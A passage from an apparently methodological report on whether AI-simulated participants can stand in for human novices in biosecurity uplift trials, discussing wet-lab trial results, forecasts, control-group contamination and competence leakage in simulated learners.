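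Whatever the exact figure, many people tried to describe in words what they saw at the bench, or did not ask about it at all. A simulated novice has no bench to look at, so the designer has to describe the scene. A designer who writes "the liquid is cloudy" has already picked out what matters, which is part of the novice's work.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison slightly understates how much participants valued AI, since those who did could divide their votes among several models. Still, people with free access to the best models of the day continued to watch videos, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. A text-only participant could read a video's transcript, but would lose most of what made the video useful.

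People who used AI more were not clearly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 1.39 for a one-standard-deviation increase in use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a small harm. The comparison was also not randomized, and people whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help. A simulation would not match these records if it assumed either that every extra question improves the result or that questions make no difference.

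A test of reasoning with shapes and patterns predicted success at cell culture better than prior biology experience, which varied little in this group and did not predict success. This complicates attempts to simulate a novice by telling a capable model to forget its biology. The model would keep its reasoning ability, which appears to have mattered more in this trial than the small differences in background.

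Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm came to think the models helped less, while those in the internet-only arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change in trust to the models' limitations. A simulated participant that starts each session with no memory of earlier bad advice has no reason to lose trust.

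Twenty-five of the 153 participants stopped early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having completed the trial. Among the 128 who kept attending, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the internet-only arm succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Simulated participants attend every session, so in that respect they are most comparable to these 128. However, the people who stay in each arm may differ in ways that random assignment no longer balances, and real attackers can also give up. The designer should choose either all 153 or the 128 as the target before running the simulation, because it would be too easy to pick whichever group matches better afterwards.

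### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. At the bench it includes keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A novice can read a written procedure that calls for these things and still be unable to do them.

In a text-only simulation, a participant who writes "I transfer the sample" is taken to have done it successfully. To account for clumsiness, the designer has to set an error rate for each step, and small changes in that rate have large effects. If simulated novices carry out each step of a 20-step procedure correctly 95% of the time, about 36% of them will complete it. At 98% per step, about 67% will, and at 90%, about 12% will. Unless the rates come from human trials, the result mostly reflects the designer's guess.

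Reporting only the risk ratio avoids having to guess how often novices make physical mistakes, provided they make them equally often in both arms. The error rate then cancels out, and the ratio compares how well the two arms planned. But this assumes that AI doesn't improve people's handling of materials, which is one of the things bench trials are meant to test. The Active Site results give some reason to doubt the assumption. In pipetting, the most purely manual of the five tasks, the median number of attempts before success was five with AI and eight without.

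How far tacit knowledge protects against misuse is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers almost any know-how an experiment needs, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. The trial supports them in part. More than half of the novices managed cell culture without AI or a teacher, even though it depends heavily on sterile technique and visual judgement. Fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning, much of which is choosing sequences and materials on a computer.

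Tacit knowledge therefore can't explain the whole trial result. Some of what stopped people was wrong information, and that part of the difficulty can be simulated in text. But the participants had a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, so their success at cell culture doesn't show that they would manage it in a garage. For virus production, where only 12% and 18% succeeded, the published results don't distinguish bad decisions from bad handling.

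### Possible stand-ins for the bench

The cheapest replacement for a physical laboratory would be a software one, in which the simulated participant chooses an action and a program works out what happens next. The program can penalise a forgotten step or a wrong quantity, but it can't produce the kinds of failure that its programmers did not think of, and novices often fail in those ways.

Using another LLM instead of a program to describe the results could be worse. When Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. That advice leaves a real novice confused, but an LLM describing an imaginary laboratory might say the button is there, and the bad advice would appear to work.

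Some software tests avoid this problem by using real data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI chose raw results because they include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that published papers tend to leave out. Such a test can show whether a model would recognise a problem once somebody has recorded it properly, but not whether a novice would have obtained usable data or thought to ask.

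An agent could send its procedure to an automated laboratory, where robots would carry it out and make a physical product to test. But a robot measures liquids accurately from the first day, while about a fifth of Active Site's participants never met the standard for pipetting. The experiment would therefore overstate what a novice could do by hand. It would show what a person with access to automation could do, which is a risk worth studying in its own right, but one that Hong and colleagues explicitly exclude from their estimate.

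A simulated novice can also make the decisions while a person carries them out. If that person is a trained technician, their skill affects the result, which is a physical form of competence leakage. A good technician will correct a badly worded instruction without noticing. If the person is untrained, the skill level is right, but the researchers again need volunteers, safety training and laboratory time, and lose most of the savings. The only bench evidence here on live spoken guidance comes from the Los Alamos prototype, whose users found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The prototype used an old model, so its particular errors, such as the imaginary button, are a poor guide to those of current models. The volunteers' trouble in pointing a camera at their work may persist with newer models.

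Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a compromise. Researchers would run a large human trial, find the exact points at which AI helps or misleads people, and turn those points into video, sound and text tests for every new model. A test might show a recording of a novice's failed attempt and ask what went wrong. The recording preserves real mistakes and real equipment, unlike an invented scene. However, the recorded novice can't respond to the new model's advice, so the test measures whether the advice is right, not whether the novice could have used it. Someone must also fund the human trial first.

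### Forecasts as a rival method

Researchers who can't run a bench trial can also ask well-informed people to predict its result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute survey about the Active Site trial. Before anyone knew the outcome, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted how many participants would complete the core sequence.

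The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, while the actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they knew most about the work. The groups were too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best, but every group's median forecast was too high for both arms.

The forecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help. Because few participants succeeded, the 95% intervals for the true completion rate are wide, running from about 3% to 14% without AI and from about 2% to 13% with it. The forecast of 12% for unaided novices falls within its interval, but the forecast of 27% for novices with AI does not.

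The virologists' two forecasts look much better when judged only by their ratio, 1.33, which is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. The virologists got the ratio about right even though both of their predicted success rates were far too high. A simulation could do the same, which is one more reason to check each arm separately.

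These forecasts also set a minimum standard for a simulated bench trial. One that can't come closer than 8% and 16% is no more accurate than asking 30 superforecasters, and it takes more work. It may also make the same error, because the simulator model has to infer from written material how people perform with their hands, and AI had looked most helpful on written tests.

The forecasters' risk estimates changed only slightly after they learned the result. Their initial median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When the institute asked them to imagine a new trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A simulation that wrongly showed a fivefold uplift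 could therefore lead experts to roughly double their estimate of the risk, if they trusted it as much as a human trial.

Respondents to the second survey also forecast the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures may be too low. But a repeat with only about 75 people per arm could not distinguish 7% from the 2025 figure of 5.2%, so it would be a weak test of the forecast or of a simulation that agreed with it.

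## Choosing which arm and which steps to simulate

A trial designer could use AI agents to replace the participants in both arms, to replace only those who use the model, or to do part of a participant's work and leave the rest to a person. The choice depends on which parts of the work can be represented in text and on how the designer handles the comparison group, because a simulated participant without AI access is itself an AI model.

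### Six steps of assisted work

Vaccaro and colleagues urge researchers to explain how a model improves people's performance, for example by supplying information they lack or suggesting approaches they would not have considered. When designing a simulation, it helps to follow the work in order, as a person frames the problem, asks the model about it, receives an answer, judges it, acts on it and recovers from errors. People can lose some of the model's help at any of these steps, as a trial of medical advice has shown, so a designer needs human data for each one.

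Framing the problem means deciding what needs solving. In a written trial, the organisers do much of this by handing out an assignment. In the Active Site trial, participants received only goals and chose which task to work on, so they had to discover what they didn't know. A simulation can represent their decisions in text, but to make those decisions realistic, its designer would need records of what people looked up first, which tasks they put off and which materials they requested.

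Asking the model questions is the step best suited to text, since most questions are already text, but the model's answers depend on who is asking. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that an expert who tested the model for Anthropic found fewer critical errors when an expert user questioned it. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that a simulated novice who asks an expert's questions will get better answers than a real novice would. Hong and colleagues found that their novices obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the model had to analyse DNA sequences. Chat logs are the obvious data for this step, but Active Site's logs come from people who had taken a four-hour course on using LLMs, so they may contain better questions than an untrained novice would ask.

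Even when an agent and a person receive the same answer, the agent processes all of it, while the person may skim it and miss the sentence that matters. Zhang and colleagues found signs of frustration 38.6 percentage points more often in responses written with LLM access, and tentatively attributed this in part to wordy or confusing output. Comparing the model's replies with the notes people made from them would give a rough idea of how much people took in.

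Judging is probably the hardest step to simulate in text. An agent can easily write "I don't trust this answer", but the verdict should come from someone who can't tell whether the answer is right. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are correct. The participant accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. In place of each rejected answer the participant submits their own, which is right with probability r. Then:

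accuracy = c·a + [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − b)]·r

In an invented example, the model is right half the time, and the participant accepts 70% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A novice whose own answers are right 5% of the time will score about 37%, below the model's 50%. A simulated novice with the same habits, but whose own answers are right half the time, will score 52.5%, above the model. A simulation that copies people's habits of trust can therefore still score too high if the simulator model's own answers are better than a novice's.

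An attempt to check the model's output occurred in 83.1% of cases, but that figure gives neither a nor b. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants for a best guess at regular intervals. Researchers could compare those guesses with the model's replies to estimate how often people kept a right answer and how often they abandoned one.

A participant acts on an answer by writing it up or by handling materials at the bench. An agent can do the writing, but the failure rates for bench work have to come from human trials. *HumanStudy-Bench*, a platform that rebuilds published experiments for AI participants, excludes studies that need specialised equipment.

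Recovering from an error requires something outside the conversation to reveal it. In a coding task, a faulty program crashes and the agent sees the same message a person would. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five participants tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 papers, with and without an AI agent's help. The agent's help shortened the work and made obstacles easier to get past. The researchers published detailed terminal logs, and records of this kind could be used to calibrate this step in simulations of computer-based biology tasks. But the study was small, came from another field and had no verified correct results, so it can show that participants got past obstacles but not that they reached the right answer.

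Active Site's participants could submit DNA for sequencing and learn within 24 hours whether they had assembled it correctly. A text simulation would have to invent the sequencing result. Asking people how they recovered from errors is also not a good substitute for logs. Only 12% of Zhang and colleagues' participants rated error detection the most useful form of help, but by an LLM's count, responses written with LLM access were 37 percentage points more likely to include the correction of a major error. The 95% interval was wide, at about 6 to 67 points.

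### The comparison group already contains an AI model

Organisers of human trials try to keep AI out of the internet-only arm. Active Site's firewalls blocked even the AI summaries on search pages, but four of the 76 internet-only participants still reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI summaries, and logged every LLM call on their own platform. They could not rule out use elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of models by the control group as a threat to any claim that AI access caused a difference.

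A firewall cannot keep AI out of a simulated internet-only arm, because every participant is an AI model. The simulation compares a simulator model that has the internet with one that has both the internet and the model under test. It therefore measures how much the tested model helps another model, instead of how much it helps a person, which is what the human trial measures.

The result then depends on which simulator the designer picks. A simulator about as capable as the model under test will improve little by consulting it, so the risk ratio will be close to 1 even if the model would help a real novice a great deal. With a much weaker simulator, the ratio will mostly reflect the gap in capability between the two models.

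*HumanStudy-Bench* defines a simulated participant as a model plus a specification of its role, background, memory and tools. A designer can write "you have never studied biology" into the specification, but the model still has the biology it learned in training. Newer simulator models have learned more biology, so this problem may get worse.

The contamination matters less when a trial tests whether a new model helps more than an existing one, as in the pre-release trial of Beam. Both arms then use a model, so neither has to represent people without AI. Leaked knowledge can still hide a difference between the two models, because a simulated participant that can do the task alone will succeed with either.

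The figures in the following table are invented to show what can go wrong when the question is the usual one.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points |
| Simulation that leaks knowledge in both arms | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points |
| Simulation that restricts knowledge but asks expert questions | 10% | 60% | 6 | 50 points |

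In the leaky simulation, half of the participants succeed using biology that a novice would lack. The model under test can therefore add little, and the ratio of 1.2 makes it look almost harmless. In the simulation with restricted knowledge, the designer has stopped the simulated novices from solving the task unaided, and their score without the model matches the human one exactly. But they still know what to ask the model. This advantage has no effect in the internet-only arm, so a designer who checked only that arm would have found nothing wrong.

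Simulation can therefore understate or overstate uplift. A developer that believed the ratio of 1.2 might release a model that doubles novices' success rate, and one that believed the ratio of 6 might withhold a model unnecessarily. Nobody can call a simulated result cautious without knowing which of the two faults is larger. The faults can also cancel out, as when simulated success rates of 30% and 60% give the correct ratio of 2.

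A designer who knew that the human baseline was 10% might try to correct the leaky result. Subtracting the extra 40 points from both arms gives the correct 20% for the AI arm, but only because the example adds 40 points to each arm. Leaked knowledge could at least as plausibly turn the same share of failures into successes in each arm. That share must be 44% to raise 10% to 50%, and reversing the same effect in the AI arm gives 28%. The designer can't tell from the human baseline which correction to use. Choosing between them would require human results from the AI arm, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

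### Simulating both arms, one arm or only the conversation

Simulating both arms keeps the task, time limit and graders the same for everyone. If people have already done the task with only the internet, the designer can also easily spot the contamination by comparing results, and should stop if simulated participants score 50% where humans scored 10%. But a match in the internet-only arm doesn't validate the other arm, as the invented figures show.

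Simulating only the AI arm and comparing it with people from an earlier trial removes the AI from the comparison group. It also reverses the effect of leaked knowledge. The leaky simulation scores 60% with the model, and dividing that by the human score of 10% gives a ratio of 6 instead of 1.2. If leaked knowledge is the main fault, this design overstates uplift, so it is more useful for warning of possible uplift than for measuring it. A low score would be reassuring only if the simulated participants were not failing for some other reason, such as refusing the task.

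The earlier participants must also have worked under the same conditions, because even small changes can affect scores. Anthropic gave the experts in its Claude Opus 4 trial two days and those in its Claude Opus 4.5 trial four, and the group without a model scored higher with the extra time. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from its own trial. The experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, and the reported ratio of 1.97 implies a control score of about 0.34. Those with Opus 4 averaged 0.498, and the ratio of 1.82 implies a control score of about 0.27. If Anthropic had reused the older control group, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, above the twofold uplift that Anthropic had set in advance as an important signal of increasing capability.

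Baselines for novices are scarce. In his account for METR, Righetti lists a baseline for novice ability as one of the Active Site trial's main contributions, because people had disagreed so much about how able novices were. The trial's planners had expected nearly three times as many unaided completions as they got, so dividing a simulated success rate by their estimate would have given a ratio about a third as large as dividing it by the measured baseline. The measured baseline is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%, so a simulated success rate of 20% could be anywhere from 1.4 to nearly 7 times the baseline. It also covers only bench work, so a simulation of a written task would need a baseline from a written trial.

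An AI agent could also question the model under test, with real novices then reading the transcript, deciding what to believe and writing the answer that graders score. Other novices would do the same task with only the internet. The comparison group would then be entirely human, and the novices judging the model's answers would actually be ignorant of the subject.

The agent may still ask questions that no novice would think of, which gives the readers better material than they could have obtained themselves. A designer can reduce this problem by starting each conversation with a question that a novice asked in an earlier trial. But after the model replies, the agent has to write the next question itself, because the earlier novice was responding to a different answer. Readers who find the transcript confusing, however, can't ask follow-up questions, which could lower the score.

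This design saves less than a full simulation, since the researchers still have to recruit and supervise people for both arms. Reading a transcript should take less time than holding the conversation, and several people can judge the same transcript, which shows how much novices' judgements of the same advice differ. But judgements of the same transcript are not independent, so fifty people reading five transcripts provide much less evidence about the model than fifty people who each held a conversation.

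### The standalone score as a rough ceiling

The simplest option is to leave out the user and treat the model's standalone score as the most that an assisted novice could achieve. This assumes that someone who knows nothing about a subject can pass on the model's answer or spoil it, but can't improve it. If the model alone succeeds 5% of the time, novices using it should succeed no more than 5% of the time, which would limit the difference between the arms to 5 percentage points. A high score is much less informative, because novices may use only part of what the model offers.

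The ceiling fails when a person adds something the model lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio that shows when this has happened:

S = (score of people with AI) ÷ (score of people alone or of AI alone, whichever is higher)

An S above 1 means that the combination did better than either did alone. For Zhang and colleagues' novices, S was well below 1 on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench. On Humanity's Last Exam it was about 1.3, assuming novices without LLMs scored below the best standalone model.

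Besides the questions that a few participants found online, unequal test conditions could explain this result. The standalone models answered from a single prompt, while the novices could search the web, consult several models and send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes long reports. The novices may have had better tools and added little biology knowledge of their own. But an attacker would have the same tools, so the standalone score was still too low to serve as an upper bound.

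A person using several models can score above the ceiling even without a search engine. Suppose one model answers the first half of a test correctly and another answers the second half. Each scores 50% alone, but a person who could tell which one to believe would score 100%. Refusals can also make the ceiling too low. On their long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave a standalone model zero whenever it refused, although a model that refuses a whole assignment may still answer some of a user's questions. The ceiling doesn't apply to bench work, because a model can't do the physical steps and would score zero on virus production, whereas 18% of Active Site's AI arm succeeded.

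An evaluator can make the ceiling less likely to be too low by giving the standalone model the tools a user would have and counting its best result over several attempts. Anthropic reports the best of five attempts on one of its virology tasks. Both methods also make the ceiling more likely to be high, and a high ceiling can't rule out uplift.

When the ceiling is high and a recent human baseline exists for the same written task, simulating both arms is probably the best choice. The designer can then calculate the ratio twice, dividing the simulated AI arm's result first by the simulated internet-only arm's and then by the human baseline. For the leaky simulation in the example, these ratios are 1.2 and 6, and the true value of 2 lies between them. A wide gap like this suggests that the simulator is using knowledge a novice wouldn't have, but a narrow gap doesn't rule that out, because the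 simulation that asked expert questions gives 6 both times.

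## Building a simulated novice that does not know too much

A simulated novice must lack the biology knowledge that a trial tests but still read, search and ask questions like an ordinary adult. Telling a capable model to behave this way rarely works. Most of the evidence comes from education, where researchers build simulated pupils to try out AI tutors and train teachers. The rest comes from simulated survey respondents and game characters. Nobody appears to have tested any of the remedies on simulated biology novices.

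### Why telling a model to act as a novice fails

A model playing someone who has never studied biology has to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox and argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned. The model's mistakes start from an expert's view of the problem, so they can look like small departures from the right answer instead of a real learner's consistent misunderstandings.

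Developers also train chat models to be correct and helpful, which makes it harder for them to play a novice. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds that an instruction to play a weak student sets a level of ability but doesn't specify what the student knows or where they would go wrong, so the model fills the gap from its own knowledge. The model's knowledge and its training to be helpful are separate causes, so a remedy can address one without the other.

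Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied competence leakage in conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. Xu and colleagues chose the 130 transcripts because each contained a violation, so their results show how common each kind of violation was relative to the others, but not how often simulated pupils commit them. Across three teaching scenarios, 36.5% to 66.9% of the violations involved knowledge or methods that the profile ruled out. In 8% to 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the lesson when it was supposed to do neither.

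They then recreated the moments when pupils had known too much. When GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original pupils, received only the teacher's last question, it broke the profile again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases. With the earlier conversation included in its instructions, it did so in 90.0%. In a science scenario, the rates were 21.6% and 47.1%. A designer who tests a simulated novice with single questions will therefore probably underestimate how much knowledge it leaks in a long conversation. Letting the model reason for longer does not reliably fix this, since GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation at high reasoning effort than with none.

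### How much leaks

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% correctly and the lowest-scoring model 95.6%. Asking for a typical pupil every time may explain why the simulated scores varied so little, but it doesn't explain why their average was so high.

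The answers to a reading test are in the passage, so this result shows a model failing to hold back a skill. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model can hold back facts. They gave lists of obscure real items, such as food additives and household chemicals, to personas with little knowledge of the subject. Each item was paired with an invented one, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item.

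In 96 questions put to each of two models, the personas never claimed to know a real item. But on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and all five models in the experiment showed this effect. They rated household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower than the twins. Familiarity with a real name alone would be expected to raise both kinds of rating, so the drop suggests that the models used what they knew about the hazards.

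Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, and a person who has never heard of a chemical may still find its name alarming. But the study shows that asking a simulated novice what it knows is a poor way to check its knowledge. A small bias could also add up over a long procedure. In paired comparisons, the personas preferred the favourable real item about 59% of the time, if ties are split evenly. Suppose a novice faces ten choices between a right and a wrong material. Guessing gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time, while picking the right material 59% of the time gets all ten right about 0.5% of the time, a fivefold increase without any help from the model under test.

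In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models information that the characters they played could not know. In one of the 480 scenes, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears someone say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a companion asks what was said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the rate at which models mentioned the twin's facts from the rate at which they mentioned the scene's own. For 11 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. When asked separately, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive.

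Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked knowledge their character was not supposed to have. GPT-6 Sol, for example, leaked at most 1 point in every main condition and still used nearly everything its character was allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. It leaked 26 points when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, and 3 points when it reasoned for longer. These results are the best evidence that instructions alone can keep a simulator within the limits of its character's knowledge.

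It is weaker evidence for biology than it looks, because the scene marked the hidden fact as inaccessible, while nothing marks which parts of a model's biology knowledge a novice would lack. Good behaviour also depended on the format of the input. One open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. Changing several features together took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. A designer who has tested a simulated novice in one format should therefore retest it after rewriting the prompt.

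### Writing down what the novice knows

Yuan and colleagues propose that every simulation should specify in writing what the learner can draw on (concepts, methods and resources), what causes their errors, and how their knowledge changes. They grade these specifications from E0 to E4. An instruction like "act as a novice" is E0, because it specifies none of these. A fixed list of known and unknown topics is E1. At E2, the list changes on an outside schedule, such as a curriculum. At E3, stated misconceptions produce the errors, and at E4 the designer has fitted what the learner knows and how that changes to records of real people.

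The proposal includes no measured gains, but Jiang and colleagues tested a version that added written limits on knowledge and reasoning to the prompt. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of questions correctly. Simulated versions of these students scored 83% with a plain role-play instruction and 81% with the written limits.

Specifying what a simulated novice doesn't know works better when the missing knowledge is a single fact. In Zhang's scenes, stating that the character did not speak the language lowered the leak by about 33 points, though it remained between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 open-weight models.

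In biology, the list would be hard to write. Half of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields, so "knows no biology" would be wrong for many of them, and a designer can't be sure what a film graduate remembers from school. They could give recruits a short test of basic biology and write a specification for each person. The simulator may not stay within these written limits, but readers could check its transcripts against them.

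### Withholding information from the simulator

A simulator can't leak information it never received, so Zhang used a program to filter the input. The program had access to what each character could perceive, and it replaced every hidden event with its visible part, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Across the open-weight models, the average leak fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters lost none of the information they were allowed to use. When the models did the filtering themselves, they also removed permitted content. For example, use of permitted private messages fell by 41 points.

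In an uplift trial, a program could filter the simulator's input to exclude the grading criteria, the designers' notes and any paper the novice has not opened. These precautions are easy to implement, and every simulation should include them, but they don't remove the biology stored in the model's parameters, which is the main problem.

Balog and Bakken also limited how much of the permitted material the simulator could use. The model read the passage, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered from those facts alone, without the passage. The researchers took the number four from research on human memory and did not tune it to the pupils' scores. The table shows the gap between each simulated average and the real pupils' average, and the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulation and for the pupils (1 is a perfect match).

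| Who answered | Gap in average score, instruction only | Gap with four facts | Match on hard questions, instruction only | Match with four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.287 | 0.129 | 0.255 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.285 | 0.031 | 0.290 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.279 | 0.037 | 0.241 | 0.301 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | – | 0.409 | – |
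| Other real pupils | 0.026 | – | 0.895 | – |

The limit brought the averages much closer but hardly changed which questions the simulated pupils got wrong. Random guessing matched the real pupils' pattern of errors better, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder both to guess and to answer. When the model instead saw the question first and then picked two facts to answer it, the match rose to 0.455 at best, but the average scores stayed far too high.

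Balog and Bakken also tried flipping correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score equalled the pupils'. The match on hard questions fell to nearly zero. This matters for an uplift trial because a model helps most at the steps where novices get stuck. A simulated novice that has the right overall score but fails at different steps from real novices would produce a wrong estimate of how much a particular model helps.

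In biology, the memory limit could apply to the replies of the model under test. The simulator would receive only a few points from each long answer, and the designer could decide how many based on the notes that novices took in earlier trials. But a biology simulator may be able to fill in whatever the designer has removed, which a pupil could not do because the missing facts were only in the passage.

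### Predicting the novice in the third person

Jiang and colleagues stop asking the model to be the student. Their system, HACHIMI-II, asks it to predict what a particular student will do next, in four steps:

1. The model summarises the student's past answers and adds a matching profile from a large collection of invented students.
2. It predicts how this student will handle the current question, including the likely error and how confident the student will be.
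3. A fixed program turns the prediction into limits on the reply, such as one reasoning step containing one specific mistake.
4. The model writes the reply, and the system checks it against the limits and has it rewritten if it breaks them.

One question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, but HACHIMI-II predicted that a certain third-grader would average the two speeds, and answered 12.5. The real pupil also got it wrong, while three role-playing simulators all gave 12. A model's competence helps the simulation here, because to predict this error it must be able to calculate an average speed and identify where a child is likely to make a mistake.

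On the Brazilian exam, the simulated students averaged 0.384 and the real ones 0.394. For the weakest third, the simulated average was 15% and the real one 22%, so the simulation slightly underestimated what students knew. Across three sets of exam and practice questions, the simulated spread of ability was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real one than the best role-play method's. In two sets of tutoring conversations, HACHIMI-II reproduced real students' errors, matching their type, place and cause, 1.8 and 5.1 times as often.

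The gain comes from the explicit prediction, not from the change of grammatical person. Without the second step, the average on the Brazilian exam rose from 0.384 to 0.802. Similarly, Zhang found that having models write a character's lines as the scene's author lowered the leak by only about 6 points.

Simulating errors more realistically also introduced errors that nobody made. On one set of conversations, HACHIMI-II reproduced 56.5% of the real mistakes, but judging by its published scores, only about a quarter of the mistakes it generated matched a real one. Each prediction also started from the real conversation up to that point. In an uplift trial, the simulated novice would build on its own earlier turns, so one wrong prediction could distort every later turn.

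This is the most promising method for biology because it doesn't require a model that is ignorant of the subject. It does require earlier answers from each person to be predicted. The third-grader in the example had given 30. Zhang and colleagues, in their trial on written biology tasks, collected nearly 40 from each of ten novices. But those novices got only about 5% right without LLMs, so a typical record would contain one or two correct answers, which is little evidence of what the person does know. A designer would need to add easier questions on which novices differ, including school biology.

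### Training on records of real learners

A designer can also train the simulator on records of what real people did. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of many learners, so that it picked up their common mistakes, and then trained a separate copy on each individual's records. It did this for chess, English as a second language and mathematics.

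In chess, the simulators predicted a player's next move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history. In mathematics, they chose the same option as the student 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2%. The chess simulators learned from 100,000 pooled records and 1,000 per player, while the mathematics simulators learned from 23,400 pooled records and 153 per student. This may partly explain why the gain was larger in chess, though chess is also an unusual skill for a chat model.

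Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrected a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance. Their simulator did so in 92% of the mathematics cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 71%. They count a higher figure as better because they want to use the simulators to train tutors. A higher figure is the wrong target for an uplift trial, because a simulated novice trained this way could follow good advice far more reliably than a person does. In chess and mathematics, an LLM wrote the guidance after the real students had answered, so there is no record of how they would have responded to it, and real students may well correct fewer than 92% of their mistakes.

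In biology, the kind of data available is a bigger obstacle than the amount. At the average rate of use in the Active Site trial, the AI arm would have sent almost 70,000 prompts if everyone had attended throughout, which is more than the pooled records for mathematics. But prompts only show what novices asked, not what they believed. Useful training records would contain the advice and the novice's answers before and after receiving it.

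Zhang and colleagues collected regular best guesses, along with confidence ratings and notes, which come close to this. They wanted to see when models helped most, when the help levelled off, and when it made people's answers worse. A designer could use the same records to train a simulator on when to revise its answers. But the records for the written questions cover only ten people, and any used for training can't also be used to test the simulator.

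### A second model that rules on what the novice would know

One model could write the novice's replies while another rejects any that show too much knowledge. No study seems to have tested exactly this arrangement, but two come close.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) pair a base model with an assistant model. The base model, which has learned to continue human text but has not been trained as an assistant, writes several possible replies. The assistant model then picks one but cannot rewrite it. In tests on seven pairs of models, the base models assigned real people's messages about the same likelihood as their own, while the assistant versions assigned human messages a much lower likelihood than their own. Kang and colleagues report that pairing the models gave the best overall accuracy and variety.

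Using a base model avoids the assistant's habit of being helpful. Given the opening messages of a real novice, a base model tends to continue in the same manner. A few messages may be enough, so this method needs much less data than training does. But the base model still knows biology that a novice would not. The assistant model in these tests also judged whether a reply suited the conversation, not whether the speaker could have known what it said. Kang and colleagues warn that base models sometimes drift off topic and can lose track of a person's state of mind in long conversations, which would be a serious fault in a simulation covering weeks.

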